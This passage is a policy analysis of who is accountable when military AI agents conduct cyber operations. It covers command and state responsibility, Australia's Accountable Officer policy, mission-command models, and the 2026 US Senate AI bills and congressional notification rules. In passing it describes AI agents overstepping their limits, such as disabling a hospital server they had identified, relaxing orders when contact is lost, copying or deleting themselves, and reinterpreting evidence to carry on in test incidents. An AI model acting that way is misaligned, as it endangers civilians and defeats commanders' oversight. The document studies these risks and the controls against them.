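Military discipline has a lower threshold, because US military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it is only negligent. But the prosecution has to show what the duty was, which is difficult here because Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace and so leaves no published rule on how much testing a cyber agent needs. Liivoja and Väljataga report that the directive's drafters left cyber tools out for lack of time and to avoid complicating the text. The drafters therefore did not decide that cyber commanders need to know less about their weapons. A unit could fill this gap with a standing order, such as a ban on releasing any agent before testing it on medical systems. A breach of that order would be much easier to prove than a general failure to understand the weapon.

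Discipline depends on the officer's own superiors, who may share the blame or prefer to keep the operation secret, and it does nothing for the patients.

Some military lawyers conclude that there is no accountability gap, because commanders already answer for every weapon and tactic they use. Spadaro mentions this broader idea of command accountability, which includes administrative as well as criminal measures, and cites the lawyer K.J. Heller's argument that the gap is overstated.

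Somebody in the chain of command can always be made to answer for serious harm, but there is still an accountability gap if no person meets the legal conditions for blame. A colonel who loses her command because a hospital failed while she was in charge has answered for the failure, but nobody has shown that she did anything wrong. The power to make someone answer also achieves little if nobody uses it, as seems to have happened after the Patriot shootdowns.

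People who warn of an accountability gap also exaggerate it. If a well-tested agent mistakes a hospital for a military target, nobody is guilty, but the same would be true if a careful human hacker had made the mistake. Machines create a gap only where a person in their place would have been guilty. For example, an agent might record in its log that a server belongs to a hospital and disable it anyway. A soldier who did that would be a war criminal, but when an agent does it, there may be no criminal unless the commander had some warning that it might behave this way.

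### State responsibility and war torts

The state is easier to hold responsible than any individual. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state organ's conduct counts as the state's own. An army's cyber command is a state organ, so Nayak and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the action. If a private group ran the agent instead, the state would usually be responsible only if it directed or effectively controlled the operation, which is much harder to prove.

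The hospital's government could therefore claim reparation without proving that anyone intended the harm, but it would have to show that the attack broke a rule. There may have been no violation if the commander took every feasible precaution and could not have expected excessive harm. The hospital's government would also have to prove who was responsible, often against a government that denies it, and then find a court with jurisdiction. Nayak and colleagues write that no state was held accountable for NotPetya, the 2017 malware that the United States attributed to Russian military intelligence and that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries.

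The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" for harm of this kind. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can claim compensation, even if no one has committed a crime. As Malik and colleagues summarise the idea, autonomous weapons cannot form criminal intent, so the state should be responsible rather than an individual. According to Spadaro, Crootof also considers it unjust to convict commanders for a weapon's actions if they could neither predict nor punish those actions.

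Where the commander had no warning, war torts would suit the hospital case better than a strained prosecution would. But they would not punish anyone, and states would have to accept a duty to compensate for accidents, which they now do only by choice. Their usefulness would also depend heavily on whether a state could avoid liability by showing that it had taken proper care.

Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language that would put the burden of proof on the state. The state would be responsible for harm its system caused within the limits of its authorisation, unless the state could show that it had kept enough control and that the system had acted outside its programmed parameters. A government facing such a claim would need its commanders' orders and test reports to defend itself, so it would have good reason to make them keep both.

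## Australia's accountable officers and rival standards of command

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires the armed forces to record who is accountable for an AI system at each stage of its life. The policy became public in March 2026, when Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported its release. Every AI-enabled function must have an "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for its actions, decisions and outcomes. Accountability cannot pass to a technology. The policy requires this record before anything goes wrong, whereas in the Patriot and Anthropic cases people asked who was responsible only afterwards.

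### Whether the policy covers cyber tools

The policy applies to all AI that the department and the Australian Defence Force use, for fighting or support, from research to decommissioning. It lists protection against cyber threats as an intended use. It neither mentions nor exempts offensive cyber operations, so a military unit that used an AI agent to attack a network would need an Accountable Officer. On this point Australia is stricter than the United States, whose directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace.

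The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also conducts offensive cyber operations, follows its own ethical framework for AI, which leaves a large gap. If the agency supplied an AI agent and a military unit chose the target, it would be unclear which rules governed the operation.

### One agent from purchase to mistake

Suppose the Australian Defence Force buys an agent to hunt for intruders on its own networks. The first Accountable Officer might be the official who sponsors the purchase, who must document and accept the agent's risks, limitations and controls. When the agent enters service, accountability moves to another official, perhaps a capability manager. Before then, the sponsor must explain the agent's limitations and how people are supposed to control it, and the handover must be documented. The manager then delegates authority to the commander of a cyber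 unit. This delegation must also be documented, and the manager remains accountable.

If the agent mistakes a healthy logistics server for a compromised one and disconnects it, investigators can start with a list of who is accountable. The manager answers for the outcome, and the unit's commander answers for letting the agent act alone. The sponsor answers for any gaps in the early tests, because officials stay accountable for their own contributions after handing a system on. Such a list would have helped after the Patriot shootdowns, for which no superior publicly answered.

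But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, whose jobs concern equipment. It does not specify whether the commander who releases an agent ever becomes its Accountable Officer. Australian doctrine still holds that commander accountable for the unit's mistakes, so one person would answer for the machine and another for the operation. The manager might argue that the commander misused a sound agent, while the commander might argue that nobody had explained how it fails. Keeping a handover record would help to settle such a dispute.

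The Australian Department of Defence also requires only a limited understanding of an agent. An officer who has documented its limitations knows roughly what it does well and badly, but need not be able to predict what it will do in a particular network. AI must perform reliably in "well-defined use cases", a test that suits software with a narrow task, such as a spam filter, better than an agent that works out its own methods.

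The paperwork is updated when the accountable officer changes, but an agent's behaviour is more likely to change when someone replaces its model. The policy calls for ongoing assurance, so a careful officer would reassess the risks after each new model, but it does not explicitly require this. It also sets no penalty for officers who ignore the policy. The Defence AI Centre is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance, and parliamentary committees and the auditor-general can examine the results.

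### When the agent starts other agents

The agent may start helpers, perhaps one for each suspicious computer. The policy does not address this directly. Its closest passage lists "machine-machine teaming" among the ways to organise control, and leaves the choice to the Accountable Officer. Accountability cannot pass to a technology, so a human official, rather than the first agent, must answer for all the helpers. It is less clear whether each helper needs its own record of risks, or whether the first agent's instructions to it count as a delegation. If the instructions do count, software will have to record them, because no official could write down hundreds of delegations as they happened.

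*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that people decide in advance whether an agent may copy itself, how many times, for how many generations, on which machines and for how long. When an agent created a helper, software would register the helper under its parent agent before it acted, cap its authority at the parent's, and keep the record after the helper was gone. No agent could approve a request from a helper it had created.

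The limit on generations matters a great deal because the number of agents grows quickly. If each agent may start three helpers, there are 13 agents after two generations and 121 after four (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Suppose each agent asks a human one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes. One person could answer the questions from 13 agents in 26 minutes, but the questions from 121 agents would require about four hours of human work every hour. The proposal also caps the number of questions from the whole group and allows further copying to be suspended until someone has caught up.

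This design comes from outside the department and still needs testing. It would work best on networks that Defence owns. According to the proposal, it cannot prevent someone from copying an openly available model onto hardware outside the system. An enemy's server is such hardware, so a commander of an offensive agent might do better to forbid copying altogether, although slides for the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme included an example of software that copies itself.

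### Meaningful human control

The Australian policy requires an official to answer for an agent, but does not specify how much control anyone must have over it. The best-known standard is meaningful human control, which has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing that standard, but gives a fair summary of what most versions of it share. Operators need training, clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to understand what they are seeing. The system must be well tested and predictable, and someone must be accountable for it from design to disposal.

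In a network, a commander would therefore have to see what the agent was doing, recognise a mistake and get a stop command to it before the next harmful step. This is feasible on a friendly network if the agent pauses before any irreversible action, but hardly feasible when it works silently inside an enemy's network, where every message may expose it. Hepworth and colleagues add that an enemy can attack the communications link. They also see a contradiction in buying a machine for its speed and independence and then making it wait for a supervisor.

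This objection goes too far. Its proponents accept that control does not have to mean steering the machine by hand. A commander could require approval at a few dangerous steps and let the agent run at full speed between them. If the commander can neither see nor stop the agent, the standard implies that the agent should not be there. This restriction is inconvenient for armed forces, but it does not make the standard contradictory.

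A bigger problem is that it is hard to tell whether control is meaningful until it fails. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado formally had control but lacked the information to use it well.

### The command responsibility model

The US delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons has complained that "meaningful human control" obscures the real issues, and prefers its own standard of human judgment. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, tries to defend the phrase by giving it a more precise meaning. He points out that commanders control the operation and have never controlled every pull of a trigger. He would therefore call human control meaningful if it lets a commander understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate effectively if it does something unexpected.

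His main example is a weapon that hunts tanks on its own and misidentifies vehicles slightly more often than people do. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander could add no-fire areas around hospitals or require a person to supervise the weapon. The commander would also decide beforehand what the weapon should do if jamming cut off its communications. If the law required human supervision in that place, a jammed weapon would have to stop attacking.

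The example works because a weapon on a road can only hit what is near the road. However, an agent confined to one machine can still send commands to a machine in another country. In a network, "space" has to mean several limits, each of which leaves gaps.

| Limit on | Example of an order | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | Run only on these 30 machines | It sends harmful commands from them to other machines |
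| What it may contact | Connect only to addresses on this list | Someone reassigns an address to a civilian user |
| What it may do | Read and copy files, but change nothing | Heavy copying overloads an old system |
| How long it runs | Stop at 6 a.m. | The changes it made before 6 a.m. remain |
| How many copies exist | Make no copies | A program it installed keeps running after it stops |

Even together, these limits restrict only the agent's own actions. If a server on the approved list also handles appointments for 50 clinics, an agent that follows every order can still close the clinics. The commander therefore needs to know what depends on each machine as well as which machines are on the list. This is hard to find out in one's own network and may be impossible in an enemy's.

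Miller answers the worry that nobody would be to blame for an unforeseeable act by requiring commanders to investigate surprises. He argues that a weapon's act can be truly unforeseeable only once. After that, the commander has been warned and must find the cause or restrict the weapon. He quotes Michael Meier, the senior civilian adviser to the US Army's lawyers on the law of war, who says everything depends on whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable.

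The argument is persuasive for a guided bomb that misses because of a faulty part. But hundreds of copies of an AI agent could make the same first mistake before anyone opened an investigation. It is also unclear when a second mistake counts as a repeat. Suppose an agent misreads a server's label on Monday and believes a false notice on Tuesday. One investigator might conclude that Monday's mistake had already shown the agent to be a poor judge of targets, while another might treat the two mistakes as unrelated. Replacing the model could give the commander another "first" mistake. Meier's test of reasonable confidence handles this better than counting mistakes, since nobody can reasonably have much confidence in a new model before testing it.

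Miller thinks investigators will need "understandable AI", meaning systems whose reasons for acting people can review. Without it, he says, commanders would probably have to restrict a weapon severely after an unexplained mistake, or stop using it. Today's agents do not reliably give the reasons for their actions, so this requirement looks close to a ban on them. But replays like Anthropic's suggest another way to investigate mistakes, because they can show which instructions would have stopped a model even if nobody fully understands its inner workings. An agent that reports little and then deletes itself would not meet Miller's requirement.

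### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia would give up the idea of control and start from mission command, a practice common in Western armies in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and let them choose the method. Their proposal would extend this practice to machines, which could divide a task and pass the parts to other machines. A commander might give an agent until Thursday to find the server that runs an enemy's air defences, with orders to change nothing, stay off civilian networks, and report back if it could not do the job within those limits. Mission command suits AI agents in one respect, because they take orders in plain language and nobody can list their steps in advance.

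Hepworth and colleagues' idea does not solve the problem of limits in a network, because the agent has to work out for itself which networks are civilian. It also depends on what the agent does when its orders don't fit the situation. They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway, which the commander later approves.

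They present this as disciplined initiative. It probably is for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a network. An agent that relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact, because it assumed its commander would want the mission finished, would resemble the Anthropic models that read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. Miller's approach is safer because the commander decides beforehand whether an agent that loses contact should continue or stop.

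The evidence for machine mission command is thin. An earlier study by Robert Bunker reached mixed conclusions on whether machines can follow a commander's intent, mission orders and the rules of disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes on all three, based largely on the story about the vehicle. They accept that mutual trust between people and machines is impossible, which is a large concession because mission command among people relies on trust. They would have commanders rely instead on "functional confidence" in the machine.

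Their view of accountability also fits poorly with the Australian policy because they would ground it in team-based controls and norms, at the level of the whole military unit. They insist that humans stay accountable and that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. That is true, but the chain may include twenty people, and the point of having an Accountable Officer is to pick one of them in advance.

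### Orders written before the operation

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, who introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" to this debate, had a more careful answer to the problem of speed. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that because people cannot think fast enough to supervise some systems, such as cyber countermeasures, they should think beforehand and write down what they decide. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

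To write an "advance control directive", a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would run a fast system slowly in simulation so people could follow each decision. The directive would describe the system, the missions and conditions it is authorised for, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and the records the system must keep. It would set out which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which are the commander's responsibility. The officer who signs needs intimate knowledge of the system, while more senior officers need a summary of its main decision points.

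This standard requires more of a commander before an operation than the others do, possibly too much. At one minute per step, reviewing a run of almost 1,900 steps, as long as Claude Mythos 5's, would take about 32 hours, and the next run might take different steps. Planners would have to concentrate on the steps that could do harm, and they might not recognise them all.

Devitt reports that the medical precedent is discouraging. Extensive evidence shows that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and people cannot discuss every possibility. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that machines differ from people because designers can limit them, and that an autonomous system cannot change its mind about the agreement or deviate from its authorised actions.

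The 2026 test incidents make that reply hard to accept when the system is an AI agent. Software outside the model would have to enforce a directive for such an agent, and the agent should stop in any situation the directive does not cover.

With those additions, an advance directive is probably the best of these approaches for agents that act faster than people can. It would give investigators a record of the commander's orders and of what the commander knew when giving them. Devitt also holds that commanders cannot be morally responsible for a decision if others gave them only part of the relevant information. This fits the Australian rule that officers must explain a system's limitations before handing it over, and officers who leave any out share the blame.

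### Britain, NATO and the Geneva talks

Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, JSP 936, applies to AI across defence rather than only to weapons, so it should cover military cyber tools. Britain has appointed officers responsible for AI in each part of its Ministry of Defence. Australia makes an official accountable for each AI function, which should put that official closer to any particular agent. But Britain's 2022 principles for military AI set stronger requirements for understanding. They require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for it.

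NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles, including clear human responsibility, systems that people can explain and trace, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2023, Devitt considered the strategy the strongest international commitment to the responsible use of military AI. But it leaves the details to member states, so it gives the commander of a cyber unit little guidance on how much to know before releasing an agent.

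Binding rules would have to come from somewhere else, and the main candidate is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They met in Geneva in November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. However, the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November the members instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide later whether it should be binding.

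The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries with the technology were reluctant to accept a binding agreement. The Red Cross still calls for "meaningful human control", but the expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The newer wording is easier for states to accept but leaves more room for later disputes about its meaning.

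It is unsettled whether the talks cover software-only weapons. JURIST quotes UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition doesn't require hardware, so an agent that finds and disables an enemy server could arguably meet it. But the experts' mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, under a convention on *conventional* weapons, and an agent that disables servers may never directly kill anyone. An agent that took over a missile battery and fired it would be a stronger candidate. Unless the drafters explicitly include software, states will have a respectable argument for keeping their cyber agents out of any agreement.

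## Congress's 2026 military AI bills and its view of cyber operations

A US commander answers to superiors, who answer to the secretary of defense, who answers to the president and Congress. Congress can write the rules for cyber agents that the Pentagon has not published, refuse money for a programme, and question officials after something goes wrong. In June 2026, senators introduced several bills on military AI, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included much of two of them in its annual defense bill. The bills mostly suit drones and missiles, and many of their main requirements would not apply to an AI agent that attacks computers.

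### The Coons-Reed bill

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democrats on defense, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". People would have to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, the standard in Directive 3000.09, and consistently monitor any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. Operators would have to be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. The bill also calls for "an appropriate understanding" of the technology but does not specify who must have it, and the Pentagon's 2020 principle on traceability has the same weakness.

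The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers of risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails, while a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. Other AI belongs in Level 2 if it uses protected personal or medical data, or if its failure would severely affect the mission it supports. In a summary of their bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) say that the tiers scale human oversight to the level of risk. But the only extra duty the bill attaches to Level 2 is a privacy assessment, which applies to AI capabilities rather than weapons. Unless the Pentagon added requirements, a commander would have the same duties for weapons at either level.

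An under secretary would have to review each system before development and again before fielding. An approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A unit could replace an AI agent's model many times in that time. The Coons-Reed bill requires testing after changes, but officials would still have to decide whether an agent with a new model was a similar variant or a new system.

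The bill would let the under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review before fielding if the Pentagon needed the system for a real conflict. In this respect it is looser than the 2012 directive, which never let officials waive legal review. The text allows the waiver "for longer than one year", which is probably a drafting error for "no longer than".

### The Kelly and Schiff bills

Senator Mark Kelly had introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* four days earlier. "Ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator can understand the weapon's operational context, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. Weapons would have to give operators enough information about their status and "decision logic" to understand and control them. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets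 and what the operators did.

This comes closer than the Coons-Reed bill to making a commander's understanding a legal requirement, and it handles changing software better. The director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that could select and engage targets unsupervised before the Pentagon fielded it. Testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update or change in the operational environment. If these rules applied to cyber agents, a unit would have to retest an agent after giving it a new model, and probably after moving it to a very different network.

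The phrase "when appropriate given system design" weakens the duties on supervision, intervention and manual control. If a contractor designs a weapon that cannot communicate, the Pentagon could argue that supervising it is not appropriate given its design. This would be a serious loophole for the offensive agents the Army wants, which would seldom report.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, also introduced on 8 June, does the most to identify who is accountable. It would require the Pentagon to name a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. That officer would be accountable under military and international law, however much the AI contributed to the choice of target, and would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. The Australian policy's examples of Accountable Officers mostly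 manage equipment, whereas the bill's designated commander would be in command of the weapon.

The Schiff bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For an Army cyber agent, this might be General Eubank or even the head of US Cyber Command, neither of whom could know much about a particular operation. The bill partly solves this by allowing the commander to approve a class of engagements in advance. It would have been more useful if it had also named the officer who releases the weapon, because that officer can ask what lies on the route.

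Schiff's bill would also limit each weapon's permitted actions, targets, area and time, and prohibit the weapon from widening them without explicit human authorisation. A weapon that could not finish within its limits would have to stop until people had reassessed the engagement. It would need a new review if changes to its algorithms or expected opponents made it materially different. These are good rules for an AI agent, but the bill exempts cyberspace from them.

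### Which cyber agents the bills cover

The Coons-Reed bill exempts autonomous cyberspace capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature". Directive 3000.09 has a broader exemption, which covers cyberspace capabilities whether or not they could kill. An agent built to take over a missile battery and fire it would be exempt under the directive but not under the bill. Most other cyber agents would probably be exempt under both, since people rarely think of disabling a server as lethal.

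An agent's lethality depends on which systems it reaches. In the earlier example, an agent sent to disable an air defence server shuts down a hospital by mistake. Before the operation, officials could reasonably judge the agent non-lethal because it only affects computers, yet patients could die. The bill does not specify who makes this judgment or whether they must repeat it for each mission. It would be safer to judge an agent by what it could foreseeably do if it went wrong than by what kind of tool it is.

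It is unclear whether the Coons-Reed bill covers agents that defend the Army's own network. The bill sets rules for AI capabilities as well as weapons, and a defensive agent seems to be such a capability. But the bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to remove many of the AI capabilities it otherwise covers. The drafters probably copied this exemption from the directive, where it makes more sense because the directive is about weapons.

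The Kelly bill has no cyber exemption, but it has a similar effect because it defines "use of force" as *kinetic* military force, whether lethal or not. This is narrower than the directive, which also covers non-kinetic force. A commander would have to exercise ultimate human responsibility over a missile but not over an agent that deletes an air defence system's software. Sabotage like Stuxnet's is a borderline case, because code damaged physical machines without anyone firing a weapon.

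Some of the other provisions in Kelly's bill could reach cyber agents. The bill would create a repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", a broad term it does not define. Units would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never attacked. An agent that chose the wrong server but lost its connection before attacking should therefore count. The reporting would be modeled on aviation safety systems, which are meant to find causes, as Anthropic did after its test incidents.

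Schiff's bill exempts all autonomous cyberspace capabilities, lethal or not, from four of its parts, including the one on the designated commander. The exemption extends to the bill's list of prohibited uses of AI, such as tracking people in the United States without a warrant, although the Constitution and other laws would still apply.

Yet he leaves the part on testing in place. If a cyber agent counts as a weapon system, the Pentagon would have to test it in realistic conditions, look for unexpected behaviour and simulate the presence of civilians. That is more than Directive 3000.09 requires of cyber tools. The Pentagon would also have to report to Congress twice a year on significant uses of AI, including any incident that damaged civilian objects. This duty would cover any AI the Pentagon uses, including cyber agents.

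The table compares the three bills for three kinds of agent.

| What the agent does | Coons-Reed | Kelly | Schiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts intruders on the Army's own network | Probably exempt | Mainly incident reporting | Reports to Congress on significant uses |
| Disables an enemy air defence server | Exempt if reasonably judged non-lethal | Mainly incident reporting | Testing if it counts as a weapon, and reports to Congress |
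| Takes over an enemy missile battery and fires it | Covered | Covered | Testing if it counts as a weapon, and reports to Congress |

None of the bills would require a named commander to answer for an ordinary cyber attack by an AI agent. The only bill that names a commander exempts cyberspace from that requirement.

### What the Senate committee adopted

The Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. The committee approved the draft 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's language largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and adds substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted this language even though Democrats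 had written most of it.

The committee wanted systems that let commanders exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force. The systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, include a way to take manual control, and keep records of target selection. The committee also adopted an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and prohibited the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

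If the committee kept both the exemption for non-lethal cyber tools and Kelly's kinetic definition of force, most cyber agents would fall outside the central duties on two separate grounds. The repository would then be the most useful provision for cyber operations, as long as it still covered AI capabilities generally.

The Arms Control Association reports that the committee assigned the director of operational testing to check that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, while the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A smaller budget may force the office to accept the services' own test results, which would leave commanders with less independent evidence about how an agent fails.

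The committee dealt with software agents mostly in other parts of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). One section concerns an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed", and another concerns security standards for the Pentagon's agents. Congress therefore treats such agents largely as computer systems to adopt and secure, and addresses accountability for the use of force in its rules on weapons, although an offensive cyber agent is both a computer system and a weapon.

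Congress could learn more about straying agents from a section on insider threats at AI companies than from the weapons rules. The section would apply to contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they, or the developers of the models they use, have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These contractors would have to report worrying model behaviour, including deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". If the behaviour posed an acute national security risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the defense secretary, who would have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The secretary would also have to warn the head of US Cyber Command, so a commander could hear about another user's problem before a similar one occurred in their own unit.

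The section would miss some military agents. Army Cyber Command has avoided the commercial frontier models, and an agent that soldiers build from an open model may involve no large contractor. The Army's Project Griffin is far too small to reach the threshold, so the section would cover its suppliers only if they had other large AI contracts. The committee's wording is garbled, but it also appears to require the secretary to tell Congress about reportable incidents that the Pentagon discovers itself, which would help.

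### Safety, speed and adversaries

Supporters of the rules mostly accept the case for adopting military AI quickly. Coons and Reed warn that China and Russia are doing so at an accelerating pace, and that the United States could lose a decisive advantage if it falls behind. They argue that oversight "is not a brake on adoption" because it makes confident adoption possible. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) puts more weight on restraint and urges Congress to use the defense bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force as military AI spreads.

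The administration does not appear to have commented publicly on these provisions. Its June memorandum on AI and national security favours adoption by the armed forces, and the Pentagon has insisted on using AI for all lawful purposes, so the administration would probably resist limits beyond existing law. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary of the House bill, says the bill will accelerate autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons and quantum computing. Generals who run networks argue more specifically that defenders will lose to attackers who use AI if they have to wait for people.

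The argument from speed is strongest against rules that slow an agent down during an attack, such as a requirement for approval at every step. None of these bills requires such approval. Writing a log takes an agent almost no time, and an incident repository takes none until something goes wrong. Reviews before fielding do take time, and repeated testing could leave a unit with an old model while its enemy uses a better one. That is a real drawback, but the 2026 test incidents show what can happen when developers release a model without some of its safety training.

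The claim that oversight builds confidence is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. West Point cadets relied more on advice from a well-tested AI than from an untested one. But a commander would gain that confidence only if the AI agent was tested on a network similar to the one where it would operate, and if the results reached the unit.

### The defense bill in December 2026

Votes on the whole bill are a poor measure of support for the AI rules. The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026) explains in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats voted against it mainly because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor. Field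 (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between them.

On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on the bill the next day, but that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including temporary government funding. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) adds that both chambers released versions that day. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

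The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and on autonomous defences against small drones. On 8 December, it was still unclear whether the proposals on ultimate human responsibility, target records and the incident repository would become law. No commander has to follow them until Congress passes a bill that includes them and the president signs it.

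### How Congress learns of cyber operations

Congress is already entitled to notice of some cyber operations, usually after they happen. The main rules are in title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. Notices go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, known together as the congressional defense committees.

Section 395 requires the defense secretary to notify the committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers offensive and defensive operations in which US forces intend a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, if the United States is not in hostilities with that target or has not publicly acknowledged that it is. The operation must also carry at least a medium risk of an outcome such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the secretary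 decides to report it anyway.

Under Section 396, the secretary must notify the committees within 48 hours after the armed forces use a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department has approved it for that use under international law. Every quarter, the committees also receive the combined results of legal reviews of such capabilities. Neither section applies to covert action, which has its own reporting rules, or to exercises held with the consent of every country where the effects will occur. Separate quarterly briefings cover offensive operations and significant defensive ones.

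These rules fit operations planned by people fairly well, but they fit an agent's mistakes less well because Section 395 depends on what US forces intended. Suppose an agent assigned to watch an enemy network breaks into a neutral company and deletes its records. Nobody intended an effect on any country, so the Pentagon could argue that the section does not apply. Section 396 might not apply either if lawyers had approved the agent only for gathering intelligence. The committees might then hear about the mistake at a quarterly briefing or from the company's government.

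Both deadlines also start when the operation occurs or the weapon is used, not when officials learn of it, so officials can miss them without knowing there was anything to report. If a silent agent attacks on Monday and its commander learns of it on Friday, the Pentagon has already missed the deadline.

### Deeks on democratic accountability

Deeks warns that autonomy would further weaken legislative oversight. Even before AI agents, governments had been moving from large, visible wars towards smaller operations that the public hardly notices and that need little legislative support. Cyber operations are an extreme case of this trend, and legislators can often only try to hold the executive to account afterwards.

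People usually spend weeks or months planning an important cyber operation, which gives officials time to consult legislators informally or ask a colleague at the State Department for an opinion. A defensive agent that responds to an intrusion by attacking a foreign server leaves no such time, although it doesn't change the formal deadline for notifying Congress, which already falls after the event. Deeks's argument is therefore most persuasive for defensive agents with permission to act outside their own networks. With an offensive agent, someone still has to sign an execute order before the operation starts.

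Autonomy also affects how well officers can answer Congress's questions. A committee can ask an officer why a human team chose a particular server, but if an agent made the choice, the officer may have only a partial log and the agent's own unreliable explanation. Legislators could still ask who released the agent, what tests it had passed and what limits it had, which are often more useful questions.

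### Notice before deployment

The Coons-Reed bill would require the defense secretary to tell legislators earlier. A weapon that no operator continuously monitors would be exempt from the bill's normal oversight requirements only if the secretary first found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then have to notify the congressional defense committees of its intended use and wait 30 days. If any of the committees objected, the exemption would not apply.

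This sensibly puts the decision before deployment, when legislators can still ask for changes. The comparison with supervised alternatives is also good because it would force the Pentagon to produce evidence that removing the human improves the result, not just the speed.

The proposal has three weaknesses for cyber operations. Most cyber agents would never reach this stage because officials would already have exempted them as non-lethal. The notice would describe a system and its intended use, so one notice could cover hundreds of later operations in networks the committees had never heard of. The right to object also may not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot overrule the executive on its own, and a single committee has a weaker claim. The Pentagon might respect an objection anyway, since the same committees control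 its budget.

Suppose a commander releases an agent at 2:00 a.m. It finds an enemy air defence server, disables it at 2:09 and removes itself. The agent could carry out 320 such operations in a row in the 48 hours before the first notice is due. The table shows when Congress would hear of the attack under each rule.

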